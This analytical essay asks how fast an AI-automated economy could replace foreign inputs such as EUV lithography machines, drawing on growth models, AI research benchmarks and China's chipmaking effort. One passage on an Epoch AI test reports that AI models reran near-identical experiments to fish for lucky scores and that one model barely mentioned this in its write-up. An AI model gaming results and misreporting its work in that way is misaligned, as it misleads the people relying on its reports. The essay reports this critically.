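Unlike Binder, Davidson and Hadshar expect a large gain from AI directing human workers, before there are many robots. They estimate that this direction would double output by making individual workers more productive, that better-run organisations would triple it, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. The combined gain is twelvefold, which they round to about ten, and Forethought, in its summary of the essay, expects it within a few years. If so, human workers could do much of the work a leading state needs to replace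 foreign inputs, including the construction work for which Arizona is now short of workers.

Tenfold seems much too high for physical production. Skilled supervision can help people waste less and build faster, but ten times as many cars still need about ten times as much steel, and existing plants have nowhere near that much spare capacity. Moving every American plant to round-the-clock staffing raises Binder's free-labour growth rate by only about 40%. He also assumes much smaller gains from better management. The best tenth of plants get roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and in Part 3 he assumes AI could close about a third of such gaps in manufacturing. Outside manufacturing, he assumes a gain of 10%.

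### What the model assumes about foreign suppliers

Part 1 describes a closed economy with no exports, in which everything an industry uses comes from inside. The model assumes autarky, meaning an economy that can run without imports, so its 1.2-year doubling time doesn't show how fast America could grow if it were actually cut off from foreign inputs. In effect, it assumes the country already knows how to make everything it buys. The American tables record the chips a carmaker buys in the same way whether they came from Arizona or Taiwan. Once Binder closes the border, the American chip industry makes all of them by its existing methods, as soon as it has enough capacity. The same goes for the machines inside the fabs.

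Suppose that in the two-industry example, each dollar of machines includes a foreign lens worth one cent. An input-output table records the same one cent whether or not the country can make the lens itself, so it doesn't show how much growth depends on the foreign supplier. If the country can make the lens at that cost, growth falls only from 0.40 to (100 − 20 − 1) ÷ 200 = 0.395. If it can't, and the supplier stops selling, the country can't build new machines, and its existing ones wear out at 10% a year.

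Broad industry categories also hide differences between products. The 71-industry model of the transition counts both an EUV machine and a water pump as "machinery". Part 1 uses 398 narrower industries, but assigns each the average capital needs of a wider group, because the government publishes those figures for only about 70 groups. An average over pumps, lathes and packaging machines is a very poor guide to the capital needed to make an EUV mirror.

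The mineral estimates have a similar gap because they use the world's deposits rather than any one country's. Binder finds that even an economy ten times as large could get its manganese at almost no extra cost. That may be true for the world as a whole, but American manganese deposits are very poor. Dysprosium, a metal needed for high-temperature magnets, comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. A leading state cut off from those deposits would have to find its own supply or redesign its motors, and the model includes no time for either. The August essay says that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base, but it doesn't test this country by country.

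Part 2 instead holds net exports fixed, so existing trade continues and all additional production is domestic. The estimate of four to five years therefore assumes that foreign suppliers keep delivering throughout, and it cannot show how the country would fare if they stopped. American imports of AI-related products alone were worth $379 billion in 2025, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*.

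Imports that stay constant also become a smaller share of a growing economy. If the economy grew fourfold and needed four times as many chips, but foreign fabs delivered the same number as before, domestic fabs would have to supply the rest. So far, though, net American imports of computing equipment have risen almost in lockstep with investment in it, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*.

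Epoch thinks the trade figures are misleading because they leave out the value of Nvidia's design work. In its example of $50,000 spent on computing equipment, Nvidia adds $30,000 of the value and foreign manufacturers add $20,000. Counting Nvidia's share makes the United States look less dependent on foreign manufacturers in money terms, but the buyer still couldn't get the equipment without them.

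One reader of Part 1 had expected advanced semiconductors to be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's equipment every year. Another suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly even if older kinds of chipmaking were not. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of the capital to hold back growth, and that the industry could make up for long waits by producing more. He added that he had not looked into it in detail and might be missing a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

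The first part of that reply is right about cost. In his fastest-growing economy, data centres account for only 0.5% of output and robots for 1.4%. But a small share of cost is reassuring only if more money can buy more of the product. The World Economic Forum's account of China's $150 billion effort suggests that more money often can't buy more lithography equipment.

Binder's argument about labour might offer a better defence. If humans still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people, because everyone whose job had gone could move to the remaining tasks. A leader could similarly stretch a fixed supply of some imports a long way, for example by moving foreign chips from phones and games consoles to robots. The argument fails for specialised machines, though, because they can't switch tasks as workers can. A pump that a factory no longer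 needs, for example, can't be used to print chips.

Part 3 partly addresses this difficulty. It gives chip fabs a separate delay for bringing a new plant into production, counts 90 days to process an advanced wafer, and lists the slow rise in a new fab's yield among the limits that AI could not remove entirely. But it includes only the time needed to build things and leaves out order backlogs, because it does not count queues as part of the work. A country that depends on one foreign supplier may spend most of its waiting time in such a queue.

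Binder doesn't address the question in his public replies to critics either. In his August essay, he answers objections about regulation, slow adoption and tasks that robots can't do, but none about foreign suppliers. The topics listed for Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 interview with Binder, include scarce raw materials and competition, but not trade. Grilo (2026), who reposted the interview on a discussion forum, makes the broader criticism that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

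To replace a foreign input, a country has to get a first version working and then make enough of it. The model helps estimate how long the second step would take, because it gives a limit on how fast most of an economy could grow with known methods. American companies have already completed the first step for goods such as ordinary steel, cable and pumps. For these goods, Binder's results support a replacement time of a few years or less after full automation, especially as machinery and metals could double within months.

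Getting a first EUV machine to work could take longer than all the later steps. Suppose a leading state can build one machine a year and needs 32 a year for its essential fabs. Getting there takes five doublings, or about six years at Binder's economy-wide rate of one every 1.2 years. It would take about two years if the industry could double every five months, as a small industry with priority access to supplies might. But those doublings can begin only once the first machine works. Full automation would presumably speed up that step too, since it would automate engineers' work, but Binder's calculation can't show by how much because it doesn't include research.

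## The view that it would take decades or not be worth attempting

Some writers expect AI to keep improving quickly but doubt that a leading state could soon do without foreign suppliers, because companies and governments may take decades to adopt AI and the few tasks AI can't do may hold back the rest. Other writers think the leader would gain more by continuing to buy from its suppliers, even if it could replace them. Damon Binder has answered some of these arguments, but his answers are much more convincing about total output than about a single missing import.

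### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies gradually. In their account, researchers first invent better AI methods and companies build products from them. Other organisations then decide whether to use the products, and slowly rearrange their work around them. Each stage limits how fast the transition can go. A better AI model doesn't help a machine-tool maker until somebody has built it into a product the firm can use and the firm has learned to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. They call this their median outcome and give no probabilities.

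Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, repeat that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. Their example is medicine, where AI might well find drugs faster but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. But they also ask whether regulators could make the trials faster. In chipmaking, a government that fears a cut-off can shorten a permit process, but it can't do much to speed up a test of whether a mirror survives a year of use.

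Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Working out how to make a missing lithography part is also open-ended, so a lasting gap would slow the replacement of foreign inputs as well as the spread of AI through the economy.

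Binder replies that slow adoption could delay but not prevent an industrial explosion, the rapid compounding growth that begins once machines can build more machines. He calls a few years of adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like skilled recruits than like cars or trains, because an employer could simply hand them a task. Generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet.

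He is right that a late start needn't lower the later growth rate. But he allows a few years for adoption where Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, and a twenty-year delay matters to a supplier. Suppose replacing ASML takes five years from full automation. If full automation comes in 2055 instead of 2035, the replacement comes in 2060 instead of 2040, and ASML keeps its leverage for another two decades unless ordinary industrial policy produces a replacement sooner.

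However, a state might not have to wait for the whole economy to adopt AI. Adoption is slow partly because millions of organisations each have to change. Replacing one type of imported machine might require changes at only a few hundred firms and laboratories, and a government can pay or order them to hurry. They would still depend on the rest of the economy for electricity and construction workers, so the state might get a first machine long before it could produce many.

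### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues that AI's effect on growth depends on the tasks it doesn't improve. Production requires many tasks to go right, and a failure in one can ruin the whole. His lecture slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), give as examples the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, supply chains during the Covid-19 pandemic, and ASML's machines.

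A huge improvement in one area can do little for the economy as a whole. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's work by the managing editor of the journal that published it, adds that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics can also be weak links.

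Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put the idea into a formula. With a weight for each task, it is

Y = (a₁Y₁^r + a₂Y₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Y is total output, Y₁ is the output of the first task and a₁ is that task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one leaves the total finite. The formula is easiest to follow with σ = 0.5, which makes r equal to −1:

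1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …

Suppose production consists of ten equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, so that Y is also 1. AI then raises the output of nine of them tenfold:

1/Y = 0.9 ÷ 10 + 0.1 = 0.19, so Y ≈ 5.3.

If AI had raised those nine to infinity, the first term would have vanished and total output would have stopped at 10. The arithmetic is similar for the hypothetical six-year project to replace a foreign machine, where even infinitely fast research left four years of other work.

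More generally, suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of today's costs, and the output of every other task stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. Labour receives about two-thirds of American GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s = 1/3. Infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work would then raise GDP by only about 19%. The table shows this case and some others, including two in which an input becomes scarce.

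| Change | Effect on output, σ = 0.3 | Effect on output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all software tasks (2% of costs) infinitely well | +0.9% | +2% |
| AI does all cognitive work (33%) infinitely well | +19% | +50% |
| AI does everything except 5% infinitely well | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| An input worth 1% of costs becomes 90% scarcer | −39% | −8% |
| That input disappears | −100% | −100% |

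The results depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the figure for capital and labour at 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ, because companies can also respond to costs by automating more tasks. Their most persuasive evidence comes from computers, whose share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power has soared, as one would expect if computing were a poor substitute for everything else.

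### One task in twenty

Binder responds to the weak-links argument by saying that people can move to whatever tasks remain, so he thinks production could grow twentyfold with humans still doing one task in twenty. He expects that by then AI and robots would probably be able to do the last task too.

The formula above leaves this movement out, since it holds the output of the remaining tasks constant. Elsewhere in their paper, Jones and Tonetti derive what happens when workers do move. With σ = 0.3, infinitely good automation of 95% of human tasks raises output 3.6-fold if everyone else stays put. If the freed workers all take up the remaining 5%, output of those tasks rises twentyfold as well, and the total rises by

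20 × 3.6 ≈ 72 times.

Binder's twentyfold figure is, if anything, cautious by his critics' own formula. But it rests on the assumptions that displaced workers can learn the remaining job and that there is enough equipment for all of them to do it.

Jones and Tonetti nevertheless forecast slow growth, in a fuller model that lets workers move. The explanation lies in how gradually machines take over. In one version, machines improve relative to people at the pace of American private business since 1950, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. At first, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, reaching 95% of today's human tasks would take

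ln 20 ÷ 0.017 ≈ 176 years.

The growth rate rises as automation helps produce new ideas, but slowly. Another version applies the computer industry's record to the whole economy. Growth then starts at 4% a year and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes become mathematically infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task.

Those rates rest on weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast machines had taken over tasks in the past by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when each became automated. They themselves call this measurement "heroic". The past may also be a poor guide to AI. Binder points out that researchers at the leading AI companies have already largely stopped writing their own code.

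The disagreement is therefore mostly about when full automation arrives. In a working paper with the same title as the slides, Jones writes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Binder starts his calculation after all of them are gone, and in that case Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a possible middle course, a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

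The kind of task that remains also matters. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. These tasks could hold back GDP, which counts services as well as goods, but only the wiring and perhaps the negotiation have much to do with making machines. Binder measures physical output rather than GDP, and argues that whether AI can replace babysitters does not affect how fast factories multiply.

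A missing import is a much harder weak link to overcome. If an essential input disappears and nothing can replace it, output falls to zero, however little the input cost and however productive everything else has become (last row of the table). Workers freed from other jobs can move to making lithography mirrors, but even twenty times as many workers will produce none if they don't know how. Binder's reply applies to tasks that people already know how to do, so it doesn't cover getting a first EUV machine to work.

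But the table probably exaggerates how long such a loss would last. Economists estimated σ for capital and labour in general, so their estimates are a poor guide to substitution between one mirror and the rest of a machine. In the first weeks after a cut-off, σ for the mirror might be close to zero, because the manufacturer can't finish a machine without it. Over several years, engineers could design around the part, use an older process or ration the best chips, and substitution would become much easier. Fabs would also still have their existing machines.

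### Why a leader might keep buying

Tom Davidson's argument from trade begins with the premise that AI would give a leading state a huge supply of cognitive labour. This labour is most valuable when combined with manual workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. The United States, for instance, produces only about a quarter of the world's output. In Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson imagines American AI telling workers in Germany how to use existing factories there to build robots and other new products.

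For this reason Davidson expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States after AI reaches human level, even if America has a big lead. This could continue, because robots built in Germany would build the next robots there too. The US government could ban American companies from selling AI abroad, but the companies would lose much revenue and perhaps lose their customers to Chinese competitors.

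It is less clear who would gain most from the trade. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a German factory makes $100 million of machinery a year and AI raises this to $150 million. If only one American company offered AI this good, it might charge $40 million of the $50 million gain. If several companies did, competition might push the price down to $5 million, leaving $45 million for the factory's owner. Davidson considers both outcomes possible. In the competitive case, the leader would still be better off than without the sale, but the foreign supplier would gain more, and the new machinery would be abroad.

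Fast growth gives the leader another reason to wait. At Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years, capital put into ordinary factories would multiply 32-fold in six years. A project to copy ASML that delivered nothing for six years would have to be worth more than 32 times its initial cost to be the better investment. If the leader waited those six years, the same project would also take up a share of the economy's output only one thirty-second as large. A leader confident of its supplies would therefore do best to buy ASML's machines now and copy them later, if at all. A leader that feared a cut-off might still start copying now, as insurance.

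Davidson gives several reasons to doubt his own conclusion. American companies might buy the foreign factories, or instruct their AIs not to help other firms copy new technology. If AI did for America what the industrial revolution did for Britain, America's share of world output might also rise to about 70%, and it would then need less foreign capacity. But owning the foreign factories, like buying ASML, wouldn't protect America from an embargo.

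The World Economic Forum essay on AI sovereignty goes further, arguing that self-sufficiency would be a mistake even for countries that could afford it. The essay, which first appeared in *Foreign Policy* and gives its author's personal view, addresses mainly middle powers. It estimates that governments will spend more than $1 trillion by 2030 trying to own every layer of AI, and recommends that they instead become indispensable in one layer. The Netherlands has done this through ASML without designing chips or training leading AI models.

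The technical part of the argument is that the layers improve together. A better ASML machine allows new chip designs, which need faster memory, which Samsung then develops. By the time a country has copied today's lithography or TSMC's methods, the originals will be several generations ahead. This is a good reason to expect the copy to be worse, but a leader only needs to meet its essential needs domestically, and chips several generations old would meet many of them. The essay also bases its view of how fast a country could catch up on past human efforts and doesn't consider AI doing the research.

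The essay is more guarded about the United States and China. It accepts that both could get closer to self-sufficiency than anyone else, but warns that in trying, America could lose its openness and speed of innovation, and China its scale and rapid implementation. Yet its praise of the Netherlands suggests a reason to try. The essay credits ASML with "effective veto power" over a part of the industry that everyone needs. Such a veto gives a small country leverage over larger ones, so a leading state might pay a lot to remove it.

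Binder's argument about competition is a strong reply to the idea that countries might decline to automate, but it doesn't settle whether replacing foreign inputs is worth attempting. He expects regulation to slow automation but not stop it, because any state that held back would soon fall behind. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would end up with a far larger industrial base. With output doubling every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But a state can automate at full speed while still buying its lithography machines from ASML. It may even grow faster than a rival that diverts its best engineers and factories to copying them, so competition could favour trade until somebody threatens to end it.

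The United States may also be able to reduce the risk without replacing foreign inputs. Davidson thinks the most likely way for one side to outgrow the other is for America and its allies, which together produce more than half of the world's output, to trade among themselves and restrict what they sell to authoritarian countries. That group would include the home countries of ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf. China has no comparable option for EUV machines. Export controls already keep it from buying them, so its fabs must replace them or do without.

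## Whether AI research can recover know-how held by foreign firms

A state that wants to make its own lithography machines can learn a lot without ASML's help by working from physical theory, reading papers and patents, and taking apart machines it already owns. Forecasters disagree about how much it would still have to discover, and whether AI could do so by reasoning or would have to make and test parts repeatedly. Kokotajlo's six-month estimate for building a rival to ASML leaves time for very few such trials. Davidson doubts the estimate, partly because some of ASML's secrets are tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people and working routines hold but nobody has written down.

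### Copying a mirror

Ordinary mirrors absorb EUV light, so Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors from dozens of extremely thin layers, alternating between molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary reflects a little of the light. The reflections reinforce each other if the trip down through one pair of layers and back up covers a full wavelength. For light arriving almost straight on, each pair must therefore be about half a wavelength thick:

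13.5 ÷ 2 ≈ 6.8 nanometres.

A physics student could do this calculation, and a laboratory could check it by slicing up a mirror from an old machine. But neither exercise would teach them how to polish a large curved surface until its bumps are a fraction of a nanometre high, or how to keep the layers even from the centre to the edge. A finished mirror also doesn't show which methods failed, or how technicians correct the coating equipment when it drifts. Anyone copying the mirror would have to learn most of this by making mirrors.

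Small shortfalls matter because the light bounces off about ten mirrors on its way to the wafer. A good EUV mirror reflects roughly 70% of the light, so the share that gets through is

0.70¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%.

If the copies reflected 65%, the share would be

0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1.3%.

Less than half as much light would reach the wafer, so the machine would print far more slowly. A government that only wanted chips for its weapons might accept slower printing, but it couldn't accept mirrors of slightly the wrong shape, because they would blur the pattern.

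In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space. Epoch AI uses this example to show that people can usefully study a technology before anyone can build it. It also shows how much engineering may remain once the theory is right.

Published research is of limited help in recovering know-how. Liam Fedus helped create ChatGPT and later co-founded Periodic Labs, which trains AI on experiments from its own laboratory. In an interview covered in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Fedus says that papers often leave out crucial details, and that a phrase like "we synthesised this material" can cover a million choices about how to do it. He adds that papers report almost no failures, and that two groups running the same experiment may get different results.

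Periodic has struggled to record these details even in its own laboratory. Its scientists didn't much like wearing cameras as they worked, so they now make voice notes and upload their notebooks. If a company that wants to write everything down has this much trouble, someone who stole ASML's files would probably still lack much of its know-how.

### Tests on software research

The clearest measurements of AI's research ability come from research on AI itself, where the experiments are computer programs. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test they ran for Epoch AI that resembles trying to match a competitor's secret process. They picked a recent training method that people had developed, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked two AI models that had never seen it to develop a method that worked as well. Each AI model could use 3,000 hours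 of processor time but had no internet access.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its write-up. A false success like this wastes some computer time in software research, but could waste months of production in a factory.

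Owen and Bye then tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper describing the method in training, and in a separate experiment gave Fable 5 the full text. None of the three models matched the original score. The paper may leave out choices that mattered, or the models may have carried out the instructions badly. Either way, a written description wasn't enough to reproduce the result, even in a field where the whole process runs on a computer.

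Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found much better performance on the narrower skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They set eight AI research problems and had a separate AI write all the code, so that differences in programming ability wouldn't affect the result. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

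Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, needing less than half the processor time to reach the same result. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so one expert attempt cost about as much as 32 AI attempts.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. Efficiency is arguably the better guide to copying, because a copier only needs to reach a result someone else has already achieved. It is less useful for judging whether AI could overtake ASML with a new technology. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so the result may reflect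 the short length of the projects as much as the models' abilities.

The models faced different standards in the two tests, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Epoch's. TasteVal compared them with experts who had 40 hours of processor time, while Epoch compared them with a finished method that someone had thought worth publishing. Replacing a Zeiss mirror is more like Epoch's test, because the mirror is the product of many years of work.

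There are also signs that the models tested in TasteVal would do worse in a factory. Computing a score typically took less than ten minutes, whereas a mirror maker may not know for months whether a change has worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison favors the experts because they had been able to see their scores.

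The models were also worse than people at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which would be a serious problem in a process where batches vary for no obvious reason.

### From candidates to laboratory samples

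In physical research, AI has so far been much better at proposing materials than at working out how to make them. Chip manufacturers, for example, want to stack memory directly on top of processors to save energy, but the insulating layers inside the chips conduct heat poorly, so the stack gets too hot. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven AI models searched for insulators that would conduct heat well and also be strong and stable. Together they found more than 500 previously unknown materials that met these criteria in computer simulations.

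Each model also had to write a recipe for making its materials as thin films. An AI grader applied criteria written by experts in the field and found only one recipe that an experimenter would consider plausible. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that recipe, but 65 of its 80 recipes had critical flaws, as did 214 of Claude Opus 5's 222. Discovered Materials is now trying to make the one promising material, so all the materials are still candidates.

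This task is in one way harder than copying a foreign input, because some of the 500 materials may be impossible to make, whereas Zeiss already makes its mirrors. But the models failed at writing the recipe, which is also what anyone trying to copy a foreign input lacks.

Self-driving laboratories search for recipes by running experiments. Robots weigh powders, mix solutions and carry samples between instruments, and software uses each result to choose the next experiment. *Materials Informatics* (2026), a review of the field, traces the idea through early systems such as Ada, which optimised thin films, and a mobile robot that could navigate an ordinary chemistry laboratory.

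The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, became the best-known example in 2023, when its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected. The lab has since become much faster, and Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that it now works at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. People still decide what to investigate, and a graduate student may have to log in at night to fix a jammed rack.

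Kokotajlo assumes a hundredfold speed-up for technology in general. The A-Lab achieves this on small samples, which its robots mix from powder, bake and scan with X-rays. This is strong evidence that machines can speed up the early search for a material, but much weaker evidence about large precision parts, which take longer to make and need equipment that few laboratories have.

Other recent results are also limited to laboratory samples. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a system in which language models help plan experiments on air-sensitive solids that conduct lithium ions. The work covers 19 metals. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a laboratory like this can't detect faults it doesn't measure. For instance, if it tests only how well a coating conducts, it will miss that the coating peels off after a month.

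Periodic's first model, Neon, released in September 2026, works on a different step. It interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which show how the atoms in a sample are arranged. Neon beats GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. Its output is an analysis rather than a candidate material or a product. But Fedus says that soon after the company set up its small laboratory, the scientists had more data than they could make sense of. Faster analysis would therefore have saved time, at least in that laboratory.

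The US government is funding similar research through the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme. SLAC (2026), a national laboratory in California, announced in October that it would lead a project on catalysts and take part in eight others, in fields including microelectronics. These projects have only just received funding. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) reports a more modest advance that already works. The laboratory's AI agents run a complex materials simulation from start to finish, so non-specialist scientists can use it. The output is again a prediction that somebody has to check in a laboratory.

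AI has contributed to products made in volume, most clearly in chip design. Google, for example, has used it to arrange components on several generations of its own AI chips. But Google sends the designs to TSMC to be made, so this is weak evidence that AI could recover TSMC's manufacturing methods. Fabs also use machine learning to spot defects and adjust their equipment. That may help existing manufacturers more than newcomers, because existing manufacturers can train it on years of measurements from their own production lines.

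### Fewer trials or faster ones

AI can shorten the thinking between trials, and better simulations and choices of what to test can reduce the number of trials. The trials themselves are harder to shorten, because coatings take time to grow, glue takes time to cure, and a wear test has to run until the part wears.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that human engineers need 30 rounds of trials to get a mirror coating right. Each round takes two weeks of analysis and planning and four weeks of making and measuring:

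30 × (2 + 4) = 180 weeks, or about three and a half years.

If AI did all the analysis and planning instantly, the project would still take 30 × 4 = 120 weeks. If it also needed 2.3 times fewer rounds, as Opus 5.5's result might suggest, about 13 would be enough:

13 × 4 = 52 weeks.

With only three rounds, the coating would be ready in 12 weeks. The number of rounds therefore matters more than how fast the AI runs, and much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Davidson is about how many rounds would be needed.

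Running trials side by side would help only up to a point, since each round builds on the last. Jaffe and Sherburn say the same of computing, where a bigger cluster allows more experiments in each round and a longer project allows more rounds of learning.

An AI that could predict the result of a trial wouldn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 software experiments. They compared the models with a naive guess that each score will equal the last one. The best models have closed about half the gap between that guess and an estimate of the best possible prediction. If the trend continues, the best models will have closed 90% of it by October 2030. Equally good predictions for mirror coatings could cut the rounds of trials to a handful. That might be possible where simulations are already accurate, as Fedus says they are for many materials.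 But Fedus also argues that even a superintelligent system that had absorbed all human knowledge would still have several possible answers until it ran the experiment.

Reliability tests are a special case, because their purpose is to find out how long a part lasts. Engineers often speed them up with heat. For damage that heat causes, the usual formula says that a part ages faster by a factor of

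e^((E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)).

T₁ is the normal operating temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin. E is the energy needed to start the damage, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. For example, an electronic part that normally runs at 55°C might be tested at 125°C. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, the part ages about 78 times as fast in the test, so 1,000 hours (six weeks) of testing simulates almost nine years of use. If E is actually 0.5 electronvolts, the part ages only 22 times as fast, and the same test simulates about two and a half years.

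An AI could do this calculation at once, but it would first need the right value of E, which comes from earlier tests or from records of parts that failed in use. ASML and Zeiss have years of such records. Heat also doesn't speed up every kind of damage. An EUV machine makes its light by vaporising droplets of molten tin, and some of the tin can settle on the nearest mirror and dim it. Engineers couldn't study this by baking a mirror in an oven.

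A state in a hurry could install its mirrors before it knew how long they would last, and keep spares in case they failed early. It would not have to wait for the longest tests, but it might have to replace every mirror within months. This would save less time in developing the chips themselves. A wafer can take up to four months to pass through a fab, so engineers may get only about three chances a year to correct a fault that shows up in finished chips. They can test many other changes sooner by running only a few of the steps.

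Six months therefore looks too short to develop a domestic EUV machine with AI that is only a few times better than people at choosing experiments. The coating alone takes a year in the invented example, although other teams could develop the rest of the machine at the same time. Kokotajlo assumes AI far more capable than Opus 5.5, and today's tests can't rule out that such AI would need only a few rounds of experiments. No physical research so far shows AI developing a complicated industrial part in so few rounds. Until then, a state may avoid more trials by hiring people who have already done them, as China has with former ASML engineers.

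## China's attempt to replace foreign lithography machines

China has been trying to make its own lithography machines since 2002, and since 2019 its companies have been unable to buy EUV machines abroad. This effort is the closest recorded test of how long a large industrial country needs to replace a foreign machine it has lost access to. So far China has an EUV prototype that produces light but no chips, and a few immersion DUV machines that chipmakers are still testing. The test is imperfect because Chinese fabs kept importing many DUV machines, and Chinese engineers could still get foreign parts and hire former ASML employees.

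### How ASML's machines became so hard to copy

ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but Samsung and TSMC didn't use EUV for commercial chips until 2018 and 2019, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. In between, ASML installed test machines at research centres and nearly ran out of money. It also spent time on dead ends, such as trying to make the light from xenon before switching to tin, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo leads.

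Anyone copying ASML's machines can skip the approaches that failed, but can't simply order the same parts. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and its contracts bar the most important ones from selling EUV components to anyone else. Zeiss makes ASML's EUV optics in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, which made its light sources.

Chipmakers also did part of the development. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML during the many years before EUV made money, and TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that a TSMC director described them as "one team". A newcomer needs similar help, because many faults show up only when a fab runs real wafers. But no fab wants to risk its wafers on an unproven machine while it can buy a better one.

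Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002 to make DUV machines with state support, ran into this problem. It earned about $50 million from one simple DUV model in the early 2010s, then dropped the model for lack of interest. In 2011 it built a prototype of a more advanced model, and it has sold hardly any since. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate" a domestic lithography machine in its fabs.

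### The EUV prototype

In 2019 the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China. The same year, China began recruiting chip specialists from abroad with signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) summarises the Reuters investigation that reported these details. The recruits included Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology.

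Reuters' sources said a team in China finished a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers, working under false names, had reverse-engineered ASML's machines. The team used parts from older ASML systems and export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them to learn how they worked. Huawei coordinates the wider project, which involves thousands of engineers. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it has not made a working chip.

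One source said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML staff. That fits a 2021 survey in which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, asked seven industry experts what China's toolmakers most lacked. The experts rated skilled people about as important as investment, blueprints and inspection equipment combined.

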